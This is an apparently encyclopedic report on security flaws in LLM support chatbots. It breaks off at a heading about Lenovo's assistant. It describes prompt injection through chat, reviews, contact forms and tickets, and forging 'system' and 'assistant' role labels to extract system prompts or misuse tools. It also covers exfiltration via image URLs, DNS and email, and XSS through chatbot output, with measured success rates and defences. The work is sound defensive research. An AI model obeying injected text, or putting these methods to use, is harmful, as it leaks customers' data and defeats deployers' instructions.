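# Security flaws in customer-facing AI support chatbots and the disclosure of penetration-test findings

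## The parts of a support chatbot and who runs them

A customer support chatbot is a program on a company's website or app that answers customers' questions in a chat window. Older versions offered menus or matched keywords. Since about 2023, many companies have connected the window to a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on text and writes a reply to whatever text it receives. The company that offers the chatbot to its customers is called the deployer, but other firms usually run some of the parts.

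Security testers look for ways to make these chatbots reveal or do things that the deployer never meant to allow. Some testers work under contract and others uninvited, but all must decide whom to tell about a flaw and when to publish it. A flaw's location in the system determines who can fix it and how many other companies share it, so this section traces one ordinary question, "Where is my order?", through the system.

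### From the browser to the model

The chat window is a small program, called a client, that runs in the customer's browser. Hackaday's *Great trains, not so great AI chatbot security* (2026) describes the one on the website of Eurostar, the cross-Channel train company, as a simple client in HTML and JavaScript. HTML tells the browser what to display, and JavaScript is code that the browser runs. When the customer presses enter, the client sends a request to an API, an address that accepts requests from other programs in a fixed format.

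Where that request goes depends on how the deployer bought the chatbot, though the customer sees the shop's name on the chat window either way. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) set up 17 chatbot plugins (ready-made add-ons for websites) on a test site and watched the traffic. Seven were made for WordPress, the most widely used website-building software. These send the request to the website's own server, which contacts a model provider such as OpenAI through an account the deployer pays for. The other ten send the request to a chatbot vendor, the firm that supplies the chatbot software or service, and the vendor contacts the model provider. The vendor charges a periodic fee and gives the deployer a dashboard for settings and logs.

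Before the question reaches the model, the server may put it through a guardrail, a separate check that blocks unwanted messages or answers. Few companies publish how their guardrails work, but the British government has done so for GOV.UK Chat, which uses official guidance to answer questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from October 2025, the software first looks for patterns typical of personal data, such as sixteen digits in a row for a bank card or text around an @ sign for an email address. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise it saves the question to a database. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that a model then sorts the question by intent (a greeting, a request for advice, a real question about guidance) and picks a way to respond, and that another guardrail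 blocks harmful or irrelevant queries.

### What the model receives

The server puts a customer's question, such as "Where is my order?", into a longer text that it sends to the model. That text begins with the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions. A typical system prompt assigns the model a job, such as sales agent for a bottle company, and sets limits on it. Kaya and colleagues collected system prompts from 219 live chatbots. Of these, 97% included an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's scope, and 76% were minor variations on stock templates, so most deployers in the sample had written very little of their own.

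Each piece of text carries a message role, a label that identifies its source. The usual roles are "system" for the deployer's instructions, "user" for the customer, "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies and "tool" for results from other software. Model providers train their models to give system messages priority over customers' messages and tool results. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. It is a main defence against prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its deployer did not intend.

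But a role is only a label attached by the software that sends the request, and the model has no independent way to check who wrote what. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, states that earlier assistant messages need not come from the company's model, Claude, and that developers can write them. Developers have good uses for this, but it means the labels are only as trustworthy as the program that applies them.

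A model also has no information about a particular shop's returns policy unless someone supplies it. The common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before any questions arrive, software splits the website's pages into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts each question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds those passages to the text sent to the model. GOV.UK Chat starts with more than 700,000 pages. A filter removes documents likely to contain personal data, and the software splits the remaining pages, about 100,000, into roughly 700,000 passages. Small sites do the same with less care. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues tested, 15 offer to gather the site's text automatically.

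Web pages don't show where this customer's parcel is, however, so the model needs a tool, which is a function it can call, such as an order lookup or a password reset. The deployer supplies a description of the tool and the details it requires. The model replies with a call to the lookup, including the order number. Ordinary software then runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation under the tool role and sends everything back to the model, which writes the reply the customer reads. A single question can therefore require running the model twice. The tool's code, not the model, opens the order database, and any check that the order belongs to the person asking has to happen in that code.

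Another guardrail may check the answer before the user sees it. GOV.UK Chat sends each draft to an LLM that checks for unwanted advice, poor language or the wrong tone, and shows the user only approved answers.

### Where the conversation lives

Suppose the customer now types, "Can you send it to my office instead?" Without the earlier messages, nothing indicates what "it" refers to. Model providers' services are stateless by default, meaning they keep nothing between requests. In their developer guides, Anthropic tells developers to send the full history every time, and OpenAI describes each text request as independent. Something outside the model must therefore store the conversation and resend it at every turn.

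The conversation history can be stored on the deployer's or vendor's server. The browser then sends only the new message and a conversation identifier, and the server looks up the earlier messages. This prevents the customer from rewriting them. However, somebody must protect the growing store of transcripts, and the server must check that the person who presents an identifier is entitled to that conversation.

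The other common choice is to leave the history in the browser, which sends all of it back with each new message. This is simple to build because the server needs no database to continue a chat. Eight of the 17 plugins work this way, on about 8,000 websites, and so did Eurostar's chatbot when testers examined it in 2025. But the deployer does not control the machine that sends the history, so a user could change it. A server can detect changes with a cryptographic signature, a code that it computes from each message with a secret key and can recompute later. Willing (2025) reported in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that Eurostar's software attached signatures to some messages. A signature helps only if the server checks it on every message it passes to the model.

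Even when the browser stores the history, most plugins also log customers' messages and the chatbot's answers for the deployer to read. Model providers offer storage as well. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, though a developer can switch that off, and its "conversation" records have no 30-day limit. Anthropic is testing a form of storage in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

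### Four facts about the web

Most of the flaws in later sections rest on a few features of ordinary websites, all of them much older than LLMs.

- **A user can edit any request.** Browsers come with tools for inspecting traffic, and testers use programs that sit between the browser and the site and let them change a request before it leaves. A length limit or a hidden field in the chat window therefore protects nothing unless the server enforces the same rule.
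- **A session cookie stands in for a password.** After a customer logs in, the site gives the browser a hard-to-guess string, and the browser returns it with each request. The server treats whoever presents that string as the customer, so a thief who copies it may not need the password.
- **A record number is not permission.** Orders and chats have identifiers. If these run in sequence, anyone can guess the next one. Many systems use long random identifiers, which are impractical to guess, but even those only point to a record. Whether this visitor may open it is a separate check.
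- **A browser acts on HTML.** If the chat window inserts an answer as plain text, any markup in it appears as harmless characters. If it inserts the answer as HTML, the browser builds whatever the markup describes. Eurostar's chatbot returned HTML so that it could link to help pages. The same convenience can open the way to cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's code in someone's browser.

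### Who controls what

Four parties can have a hand in one answer, and sometimes one organisation fills several of the places.

| Party | What it controls | GOV.UK Chat | A shop with a vendor's plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | System prompt, source content, choice of tools | Government Digital Service | The shop |
| Chatbot vendor | Chat window, handling of requests, message roles, logs | None: the deployer built its own | The plugin company |
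| Model provider | Training of the model, including the authority of each role | Anthropic | Often OpenAI |
| Storage host | Machines that hold transcripts and searchable content | Amazon Web Services | The vendor, its hosting company or the model provider |

GOV.UK Chat has an unusually clear division of responsibility. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice, the model runs on Amazon's machines in accounts that the government controls, and Anthropic has no access to the questions or answers. One department is the data controller, the body that decides how and why the service may process personal data. Clearing the chat history on a phone does not immediately delete the server's copy, which, according to the notice, is kept for 12 months.

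A small shop would struggle to give such an exact account. Kaya and colleagues could not see the requests that reached OpenAI for nine of the ten vendor-run plugins they tested, and the dashboards showed too little to make up for this. A shop that pays its own model provider can read those records, but it also has to keep the account working. In a spot check of 200 websites in September 2024, 37 had a visible chatbot that did not respond. Thirty of those used WordPress plugins, and 13 of the 30 had run out of OpenAI quota.

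This division determines who can fix which flaws. A shop can quickly rewrite its own system prompt, but only the vendor can change how its server treats the conversation history. The most popular plugin in the study was on about 7,600 websites by April 2025, so any flaw in its code was present on all of them, and a single fix by the vendor could reach them all.

### What the chatbot can reach

The harm a flaw can do depends on what the deployer has connected to the chatbot. The most limited chatbots answer general questions from published material. GOV.UK Chat is one of these, and it makes no decisions and takes no actions for users. City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reported a similar claim from Eurostar, that its chatbot was never connected to customer accounts. Even these chatbots collect personal details, because customers type them in unasked and the transcripts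 keep them.

A chatbot that can look up an order must read customer data, and an error there may show one customer's address to another. The most powerful chatbots can change accounts, such as by resetting a password, issuing a refund or redirecting a delivery. An attacker who controls one of these may be able to do harm without reading any customer data.

Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, and that 28.2% of those had used virtual agents or chatbots. That comes to about 5% of all businesses, up from 3% a year earlier. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, the same calculation gives 14%. The survey category is broad, so it will include some agents that serve staff rather than customers.

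Kaya and colleagues found the 17 plugins they studied on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025, a rise of 68% in eight months. The rise is about 56% without the two plugins that have no August figure. These counts include some dead chatbots, since only 125 of the 200 sites in the spot check had a working one, and they leave out larger commercial platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom.

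Much less is known about what the chatbots can do. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, 144 of its chatbots had at least one tool switched on, or roughly one in fifty of the sites that used the plugin. Most of those tools searched the web or offered a booking calendar. Forty-two chatbots had tools their deployers had built for tasks such as tracking orders or transferring the customer to a human.

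Surveys from companies that sell these systems suggest far wider use in 2026. Salesforce polled 3,075 customer service professionals in March and April and found that 66% of service organisations used "agentic AI", meaning systems that take action, up from 39% in 2025. That figure counts routing a case to the right employee as an action, so it doesn't measure the share of chatbots with power over accounts. Intercom's *The 2026 Customer Service Transformation Report*, based on a survey of 2,470 support professionals in late 2025, found that only 10% considered their deployment mature. In a companion article, *The AI deployment gap is widening, don't get left behind*, Intercom wrote that many teams still used AI for narrow work such as answering simple questions. In a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders for the communications company Sinch, reported in ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting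 it in customer service*, about three-quarters had rolled back or shut down an AI customer service agent.

None of these surveys counts the three kinds of chatbot separately. General answers are probably still the most common use, and access to accounts is probably more common at large companies than among the small sites in the plugin study, but nobody has published a number for either. Gartner (2026), a research firm that surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, found that people now use generative AI to complete tasks as well as to get answers, and that they turn to outside AI tools about three times as often as to a company's own chatbot. GOV.UK Chat may also start completing tasks, as its developers plan to experiment with agentic AI and new tools. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the chatbot opened to users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026,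 when the app had 563,000 registered users.

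## Prompt injection by customers and through website content

A support chatbot reads a good deal of text from people the deployer has no reason to trust, including customers' chat messages and any reviews or comments outsiders have posted on the website. Attackers can use both for prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it somewhere the chatbot will read later, such as a product review, a web form or an email.

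A direct injection can be very simple. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which one typed request made a travel-booking agent change a price from $1,000 to $0. The agent was made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building chatbots. The person who types a direct injection does so knowingly, but with indirect injection the person talking to the chatbot may be an innocent customer, and one planted text can affect everyone whose question leads the chatbot to retrieve it.

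### Injection, jailbreaking and wrong answers

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its provider's rules. Someone who gets a shop's chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has jailbroken the underlying model, and could have tried the same thing on any other product that uses it. Prompt injection means getting a model to act against the deployer's wishes, and the request may be harmless in itself. For example, the big commercial models will all write code on request, but a shop that sells water bottles doesn't want to pay for its chatbot to do so. Kaya and colleagues describe jailbreaking as a conflict between a user and the model provider, while prompt injection involves a third party, the application's developer, whose instructions the attacker wants to override.

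A chatbot can give a wrong answer without prompt injection. For example, it might invent a 60-day policy when a customer simply asks about returns. Such an error can look the same in a screenshot as the result of an injection. To tell them apart, a tester has to see everything the model received, including any retrieved passages, and check whether any of that text made the answer depart from the deployer's instructions.

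### Why models confuse data with instructions

Older software has had the same problem. If a website pastes a visitor's words straight into a database command, the database may run part of those words as a command, a flaw called SQL injection. The standard fix is to send the command and the visitor's words separately, so that the database never runs the words. An LLM has no separate channel for the customer's words, so it receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of text and predicts a reply from all of it.

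A filter also can't just strip the instructions out of the data, because whether a sentence is an instruction depends on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that a model reads through a tool, under a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. The same email can be only information in one context and a directive to share the details in another. A shop's own pages raise this problem constantly. "Send the item back within 30 days" is an instruction to the customer, and a chatbot couldn't explain how returns work if a filter removed such sentences.

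Providers therefore rely on the trained ranking of roles, the instruction hierarchy, which the same paper writes as an ordering of privilege levels:

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

The symbol ≻ means "takes priority over", and "history" means the earlier conversation. Training uses many examples in which two messages conflict and the correct reply follows the higher-ranked one. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reproduces a harmless test of this kind, in which the system prompt forbids commas and the user asks for a Shakespearean travel plan with at least three commas. A model that has learned the ranking writes the plan without commas.

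*SoK* (2026), a survey that sorts injection attacks into types, notes that the hierarchy separates aligned instructions from misaligned ones. The model should follow customer requests that fit the deployer's purpose and refuse only those that conflict with it. This distinction depends on the system prompt, because if the deployer has written nothing about a subject, the model has to guess whether a request about it conflicts with the deployer's purpose.

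The hierarchy is also learned behavior, so it can fail in ways that a rule in ordinary software would not. Attackers write text that imitates authority. The attack prompts in the survey include false headers announcing new instructions, claims that the chatbot has entered a special mode, notices of a system upgrade and appeals to sympathy. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow the hierarchy, includes a more elaborate attack in which the attacker invents a system of numbered priorities, assigns the attacking text ever higher numbers and uses them to demand a secret PIN. To resist, the model must rely on the real role label and ignore any rank claimed in the text.

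All of this assumes the real role labels are correct. If an outsider can choose the label, the training helps the attacker.

### Forging the conversation history

An attacker who types into the chat window can normally write only under the user role, which the ranking puts at a disadvantage. Forging the conversation history gets around this restriction. It worked on the eight plugins that stored the history in the browser, because their servers didn't check the history that the browser sent back.

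The attacker opens the chat, sends any message and inspects the request with ordinary browser tools. The request contains a list of messages, each with a role label. The attacker changes the list before it leaves the browser:

| Part of the request | Normal contents | Forged contents |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier message with the "assistant" label | The shop's greeting | A made-up reply in which the chatbot has already accepted a new job |
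| Extra message with the "system" label | None | Made-up instructions that appear to come from the deployer |
| New message with the "user" label | A question about a product | A short request that depends on the made-up messages |

An attacker needs only one of the two forged messages. The server adds the real system prompt and passes everything to the model provider. If the attacker has forged a system message, the model receives two sets of system instructions, and nothing in the text shows which set the shop wrote. In effect, changing one word in the request, from "user" to "system", gives the attacker the deployer's authority. Kaya and colleagues point out that the model also wasn't trained on this situation, because its training examples showed users trying to override system messages but no system messages written by users.

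In the study's tests, a forged assistant message usually had more influence than the same words from a user. This is surprising because the ordering above ranks history below the user's newest message. The reason is probably that models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said already, so a chatbot that seems to have agreed to something is more likely to follow through on it.

Of the eight plugins that accepted forged histories, seven accepted both system and assistant messages, and one accepted only assistant messages. The most popular plugin accounted for roughly half of the 8,000 affected websites, and its vendor has since moved the history to the server. A shop would have had trouble noticing an attack because none of the eight plugins' dashboards showed the forged messages. The dashboards also recorded the original greeting even when the attacker had deleted it, so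 a forged conversation could look like an ordinary one with a strange answer at the end.

To test the practical effect, the researchers tried to extract system prompts from 300 randomly chosen live websites that used the most popular plugin. They included contact details in every request so that site owners could opt out. When asked directly for the system prompt, 1% of the chatbots revealed it. After a forged system message, 56% did, and after a forged assistant message, 55% did. Some chatbots resisted only one kind of forgery, so using both extracted system prompts from 219 sites, or 73%.

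The researchers did not have the chatbots' original instructions to compare with the leaked ones. They counted a leak when an answer contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot, and a model could have invented some of those. Most closely matched published templates, which means that they were probably genuine but also that they contained nothing secret.

The jump from 1% to 56% also overstates the effect of the label alone. The plain request only asked for the system prompt, while the forged messages included a story about engineers debugging the chatbot, which might have worked on some chatbots without any forgery. To separate the two effects, the researchers next sent the same words under different labels on their own machines.

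### Testing the same words under different labels

Kaya and colleagues built a simulated sales chatbot from 35 product pages of a real water-bottle shop and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They attacked it with three aims:

- **Revealing the system prompt.** The answer had to contain excerpts from the real one.
- **Off-task use.** The chatbot had to write a short computer program.
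- **Misuse of a tool.** The chatbot had a tool that posted a notice to a particular staff channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post a link of their own to the channel that the whole company reads. Staff might well click on a link from their own chatbot.

They repeated each attack with three system prompts, modelled on ones they had found on live sites. The loose prompt described the chatbot as a helpful sales agent and set no firm limits. The strict prompt told it to refuse anything unrelated to its role. The third added an explicit ban on coding to the strict prompt. Each combination ran ten times, for 2,430 runs in total. The table gives the average success rates.

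| Aim | Label on the attacker's text | Loose prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal system prompt | System | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| | Assistant | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| | User | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Off-task use | System | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| | Assistant | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| | User | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse of a tool | System | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| | Assistant | 48% | 67% | 71% |
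| | User | 37% | 38% | 37% |

The system rows cover only OpenAI's five models, because the other two providers' services return an error if a plugin sends more than one system message. The remaining rows cover all 11 models.

With a strict system prompt, the attacker's words almost never achieved the first two aims when sent under the user role. Under the system role, the same words extracted the system prompt in 60% of runs and produced code in 62%. So the plugins that accepted forged histories lost most of the protection that the models' training provided.

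Stricter wording also greatly reduced off-task use. Even with a forged system message, the attack success rate fell from 98% under the loose prompt to 24% under the coding ban. A deployer can write such a ban in a minute but must first anticipate the unwanted task.

But the stricter prompts did not reduce misuse of the tool. Under the user role, which requires no forgery, the attack succeeded in 37 or 38% of runs whatever the system prompt. It succeeded every time against Google's three Gemini models and Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku but hardly ever against the other seven models, so the deployer's choice of model mattered far more for this attack than the choice of prompt.

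When the attacker could forge a message, stricter prompts were associated with more misuse. When the attacker's text had the system label, OpenAI's GPT-4o never misused the tool under the loose prompt but did so in all ten runs under the strict one. It isn't clear why, but it is easier to understand why the prompts fail in general. A prompt that forbids unrelated tasks doesn't obviously forbid sending a notice, because sending notices is part of this chatbot's job, and the attacker changed only the channel and the contents. The researchers conclude that tools need their own protective instructions.

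The zeros in the table should be read with caution. For each aim, the researchers drafted five attack texts with ChatGPT's help and kept the one that worked best in trials on some of the models. Ten runs therefore show how consistently a model responds to one text, but give little evidence of what an attacker might achieve by trying a hundred others. Smaller tests with two other styles of attack gave similar overall results, with forgery raising success up to threefold. Text that began by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions did worst, probably because providers have trained models specifically against that well-known phrase.

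The 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, and their providers have since released several newer generations. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing labels and prompts, not for estimating how often attacks would succeed against a chatbot in late 2026. Newer work suggests that the weakness persists. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (November 2026) used a capture-the-flag format, in which an attacker tries to extract a planted secret, and found that eight in ten models leaked it. Because this figure counts models and the table above counts attempts, comparing them can't show whether models have become harder to attack.

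### Reviews that reach the chatbot

An attacker who cannot forge messages may still be able to post text on the website. The automatic collectors in 15 of the 17 plugins remove a page's layout and keep all its visible text, so customer reviews go into the chatbot's searchable material along with the shop's own product descriptions. Many plugins repeat the collection at intervals to keep the chatbot up to date, which would also pick up new reviews. One popular WordPress plugin can instead copy the page the visitor is viewing directly into the model's prompt.

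Kaya and colleagues measured how often this happens in a random sample of 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Forty-one accepted reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots questions such as why a named customer had complained about a product, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

That is 13% of all the shops, but more than a third of those that displayed reviews. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. The researchers planted nothing on the live sites, so the result shows that a stranger's text could reach these chatbots but not how many would have followed instructions in it.

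The outcome depends partly on the role that the plugin assigns to retrieved text. Under the instruction hierarchy, this text belongs in the tool role, the lowest rank. Only one of the 15 plugins put it there, by using OpenAI's own retrieval tool. Seven plugins inserted it under the system role, four under the assistant role and three under the user role. The researchers inferred the role for most of the vendor-run plugins by questioning the chatbot, so a few of these may be wrong. Even so, nearly half of the plugins appear to have given a stranger's review the same rank as the shop's own instructions.

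The researchers tested the effect in their simulated bottle shop. They added a comment to a product page. The comment praised the bottle, then told the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and present the results. When an innocent customer asked about the bottle, the software retrieved the passage containing the comment. The researchers counted the attack as a success if the chatbot ran the search and showed the customer links from it.

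With retrieved text in the tool role, the attack worked in 6 to 13% of runs on average, depending on the system prompt and on whether tags marked the start and end of the retrieved text. When the software added the retrieved text to the end of the system prompt, as at least three of the plugins did, the attack worked in 28 to 41% of runs. The tags helped OpenAI's models resist the attack for most placements of the retrieved text but were of little use with Google's models.

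The averages again hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 ran the rival search in nine of ten runs when the comment was at the end of a loose system prompt, and in one of ten when it was in the tool role. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the count fell from ten to zero. Three smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, never acted on the comment in the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues think the stronger models were more vulnerable here because they are better at following whatever a system prompt contains. If so, a shop that upgrades to a stronger model may make a badly built plugin more dangerous.

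Correctly labelling the comment with the tool role did not reliably prevent the injection either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still ran the rival search in about half of the runs with the loose prompt.

### Web forms, emails and support tickets

Customers also send companies a great deal of text that never appears on the website, such as contact-form entries and support tickets, and a company's AI agent may read it. In 2025 and 2026, security companies showed that instructions hidden in such text could make an agent reveal customer records. They used test set-ups, so their findings are not evidence of actual thefts. These security companies have a commercial interest in the findings because they also sell protection for AI agents, but the software makers confirmed most of the flaws and changed their products.

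#### Salesforce's contact form

ForcedLeak is the best documented of these. It involved Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, and Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a form on a company's website for potential customers, or "leads", and saves what they enter in the company's customer database. Noma Security found the flaw in July 2025 and published it in September. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

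Noma's report, which the forum user Nytro reposted as *ForcedLeak* (2025), explains how the attack worked. Most fields in the form held 40 to 80 characters, too few for a useful injection, but the description field held 42,000. Noma entered several questions there, including harmless ones such as what colour red and yellow make. It also asked for the email addresses of the other leads and, last, for an image whose web address included the answer.

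The planted text had no effect until an employee asked the agent to look at the new enquiry and answer the person's questions. This normal request made the planted text look like part of the job. The agent looked up the customers' email addresses and added the image to its reply. To display an image, a browser must request it from the server at its web address, and that request sent the email addresses to Noma.

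As a safeguard, Salesforce allowed images only from a list of approved domains, but one of those domains had expired and Noma bought it for $5. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* reports that Salesforce regained control of the domain and stopped agents from sending output to untrusted domains.

That repair blocked one way for data to leave but didn't stop the agent from following instructions in a form, and researchers soon found other ways to extract data. In April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* described an Agentforce flaw in which text from a public lead form made the agent email customer data.

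A third case followed in September 2026, when the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, an attack on the same Web-to-Lead forms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, it evaded the control that Salesforce had strengthened after ForcedLeak. It used DNS, the system that computers consult to find the network address for a website's name. An attacker can hide data inside the name, so that looking it up reveals the data to the attacker. Salesforce fixed the flaw in August, before Zenity published the attack.

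Zenity argues that the danger arises when an agent reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and also has access to sensitive data. The April case suggests that the second condition should include sending email, since that can also carry data out. Many support agents will meet all three conditions, because companies want them to read customers' messages and look up their records.

#### An inbox open to strangers

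Zenity's earlier work on Copilot Studio involved a customer service agent more directly. Zenity made a simplified copy of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and Microsoft had used to advertise the software. The copy monitored an email inbox and ran whenever anyone sent it a message.

The attack in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* used three emails and did not require any employee to click on anything. The first email got the agent to reply with the names of its files and tools. The second asked for the contents of one of those files, a list of the staff responsible for each customer account, and the agent sent all of it. The third explained how to use the agent's database tool, and the agent replied with dozens of customer records.

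Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and issued a fix in April 2025, about two months after Zenity's report. Based on its own tests, Zenity believes the fix mainly filters out text that resembles a known injection, and expects other wordings to get through. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity also found more than 3,000 internet-facing Copilot Studio agents. That number is an upper limit on how many of them were exposed to this attack, since some may not accept messages from strangers or hold any customer data.

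A related flaw appeared the next year. According to Security Boulevard, text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, could trigger a Copilot agent's connected actions and send customer data to an attacker. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection, a category much older than LLMs.

#### A support ticket that recruits other agents

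A support ticket can contain instructions in the same way. In 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage tickets. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that Costello added a line to a ticket asking any AI agent that read it to email him data from another person's ticket. ServiceNow's agents can pass work to one another, and the one that read the ticket called on others that could look up records and send email.

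Costello's test shows that letting an agent read strangers' tickets can be unsafe even if the agent can only sort them itself, when it can ask a more powerful agent for help. According to AppOmni's report, the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed, but updated its documentation. AppOmni recommends keeping agents with different duties apart and having a person supervise them.

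### Repairs for the plugins

Forged conversation histories can be prevented completely. Kaya and colleagues recommend storing the conversation on the server or with the model provider. The server can then label each new message as a user message, whatever the request contains.

A vendor that wants to keep the history in the browser can instead sign each genuine message and reject any message without a valid signature. The signature should cover the message's role, position and conversation as well as its words. Otherwise, an attacker can still delete genuine messages, reorder them or copy them from another conversation. Either fix leaves the attacker with only the user role. The experiments showed that this greatly reduces off-task use but does much less to prevent attacks involving tools on the weaker models.

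Vendors can put retrieved text in the tool role with little work, mostly by changing a label in the request. This would have helped most of the 15 plugins that collect website text. Marking where the retrieved text begins and ends also takes little work, but its benefits are uneven, as described above.

Keeping strangers' text away from the model would be safer still. On most websites, reviews and comments sit in their own containers in the page's HTML. The researchers wrote a program, UGCBuster, that uses an LLM to find those containers from signs such as usernames, dates and star ratings. They checked it by hand on three pages from each of ten shops, and it found the right containers with one false alarm, at a cost of about five cents a page. The test was small, but the method is simple enough for a vendor to try on its own customers' sites. Without reviews, the chatbot can no longer tell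 customers what other buyers thought of a product, which some shops may want it to do. Removing them also doesn't stop injections through forms and tickets, which an agent has to read to do its job.

The last remedy is to add explicit protective rules to each tool's instructions, which the researchers had an LLM do. Some rules were general, such as ignoring any text that asks the chatbot to call the tool or change its inputs. Others were specific, such as using only the Slack channel that the deployer had chosen. When the researchers repeated the experiments, attack success fell by 40 to 75%, so an attack that had always worked would still work in 25 to 60% of attempts. For a rule as simple as the Slack one, a deployer would do better to hard-code the channel in the tool, where injected text can't change it.

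The reviewers who accepted the paper also said it was unclear how these defences would hold up against strong attackers who adapt to them. The 40 to 75% figure came from repeating the study's existing attacks, but a real attacker facing the new rules would try something else.

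## Chatbot answers that run as code in a browser

An attacker who controls a chatbot's answer through prompt injection can sometimes run code in the browser that displays it. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), and it works only if the page inserts the answer as HTML without filtering it. MITRE, which maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, says XSS occurs when software fails to neutralise user-controllable text before placing it in a web page served to other users.

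Developers have long known to neutralise what customers type, but a chatbot's answer is easier to overlook because it comes from the company's own server and looks like the company's content. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that older research on web security generally assumed clear boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts of a system. An LLM's answer blurs these boundaries because a customer's words can determine what the company's software writes.

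OWASP, a community project that publishes web security guidance, calls the general problem improper output handling. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares the problem to giving users indirect access to extra functions, because their prompts can control what the model passes to other software. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) say in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that the model usually only carries the attack, and that the flaw lies in the software that trusts its answer.

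### How formatting becomes code

Deployers usually want their chatbots to show links, bold type and pictures. Many have the model write Markdown, a simple notation that uses asterisks for bold and brackets for links, which a converter then turns into HTML. If the converter lets raw HTML through, any code in the answer can reach the page. A Markdown link can also contain JavaScript in place of a web address, and the code runs when the user clicks the link.

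The German security company cirosec often finds converters that don't clean the model's answers properly. Its *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026) recommends reading the converter's source code and settings as well as attacking it, because some converters can produce buttons, forms and other elements that a tester might not think to ask for.

An image can leak data even if no code runs, as in ForcedLeak, the attack on Salesforce's contact form. Cross-site scripting (XSS) gives the attacker more control. According to PortSwigger's *Cross-site scripting (stored)*, the attacker's code can steal session tokens or login details, act as the victim and record keystrokes.

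### Whose browser runs the code

A customer who persuades a chatbot to write code may only be able to run it in their own browser. This is self-XSS, and by itself it gains an attacker little, since they already have their own cookies. The attacker could try to trick someone else into pasting the same request into a chat. An indirect injection, such as one in a product review, could reach other customers without their having to paste anything.

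In stored XSS, the server saves the code and later displays it to other people. PortSwigger considers this typically more serious than reflected XSS, where the server returns the code in its immediate response, because the attacker doesn't need a separate way to deliver stored code to a victim. Support chats are suited to stored XSS because companies keep the transcripts and employees open them as part of their job.

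The attacker often can't see the employee's screen. In blind XSS, they save code without knowing where it will appear or whether anyone will open it, then wait for it to contact their server. Acunetix's *Blind XSS* lists customer service applications and chat windows among the common targets. It also describes how a forum might sanitize a post's title on the page ordinary readers see but not on the page moderators use. A support chatbot could have the same gap, so harmless text in the customer's window doesn't prove that the employee's screen is safe.

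Code can also enter a transcript without passing through the model. Wordfence's *WPBot &lt;= 8.4.9* (2026) describes a flaw in a WordPress support chatbot that let anyone save code through the field containing the conversation. The plugin required a token with each such request but printed it on every public page. The plugin's maker fixed the flaw in version 8.5.0.

Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published two similar cases in October 2025. In INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11952* (2025), the attacker put code in a chat transcript that the Oct8ne chatbot sent by email. In INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8349* (2025), the attacker uploaded a PDF containing code through Tawk Live Chat, and the code ran when other users opened the file. Cleaning only the model's answers would not have caught the code in any of the three cases.

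### Lenovo's assistant Lena

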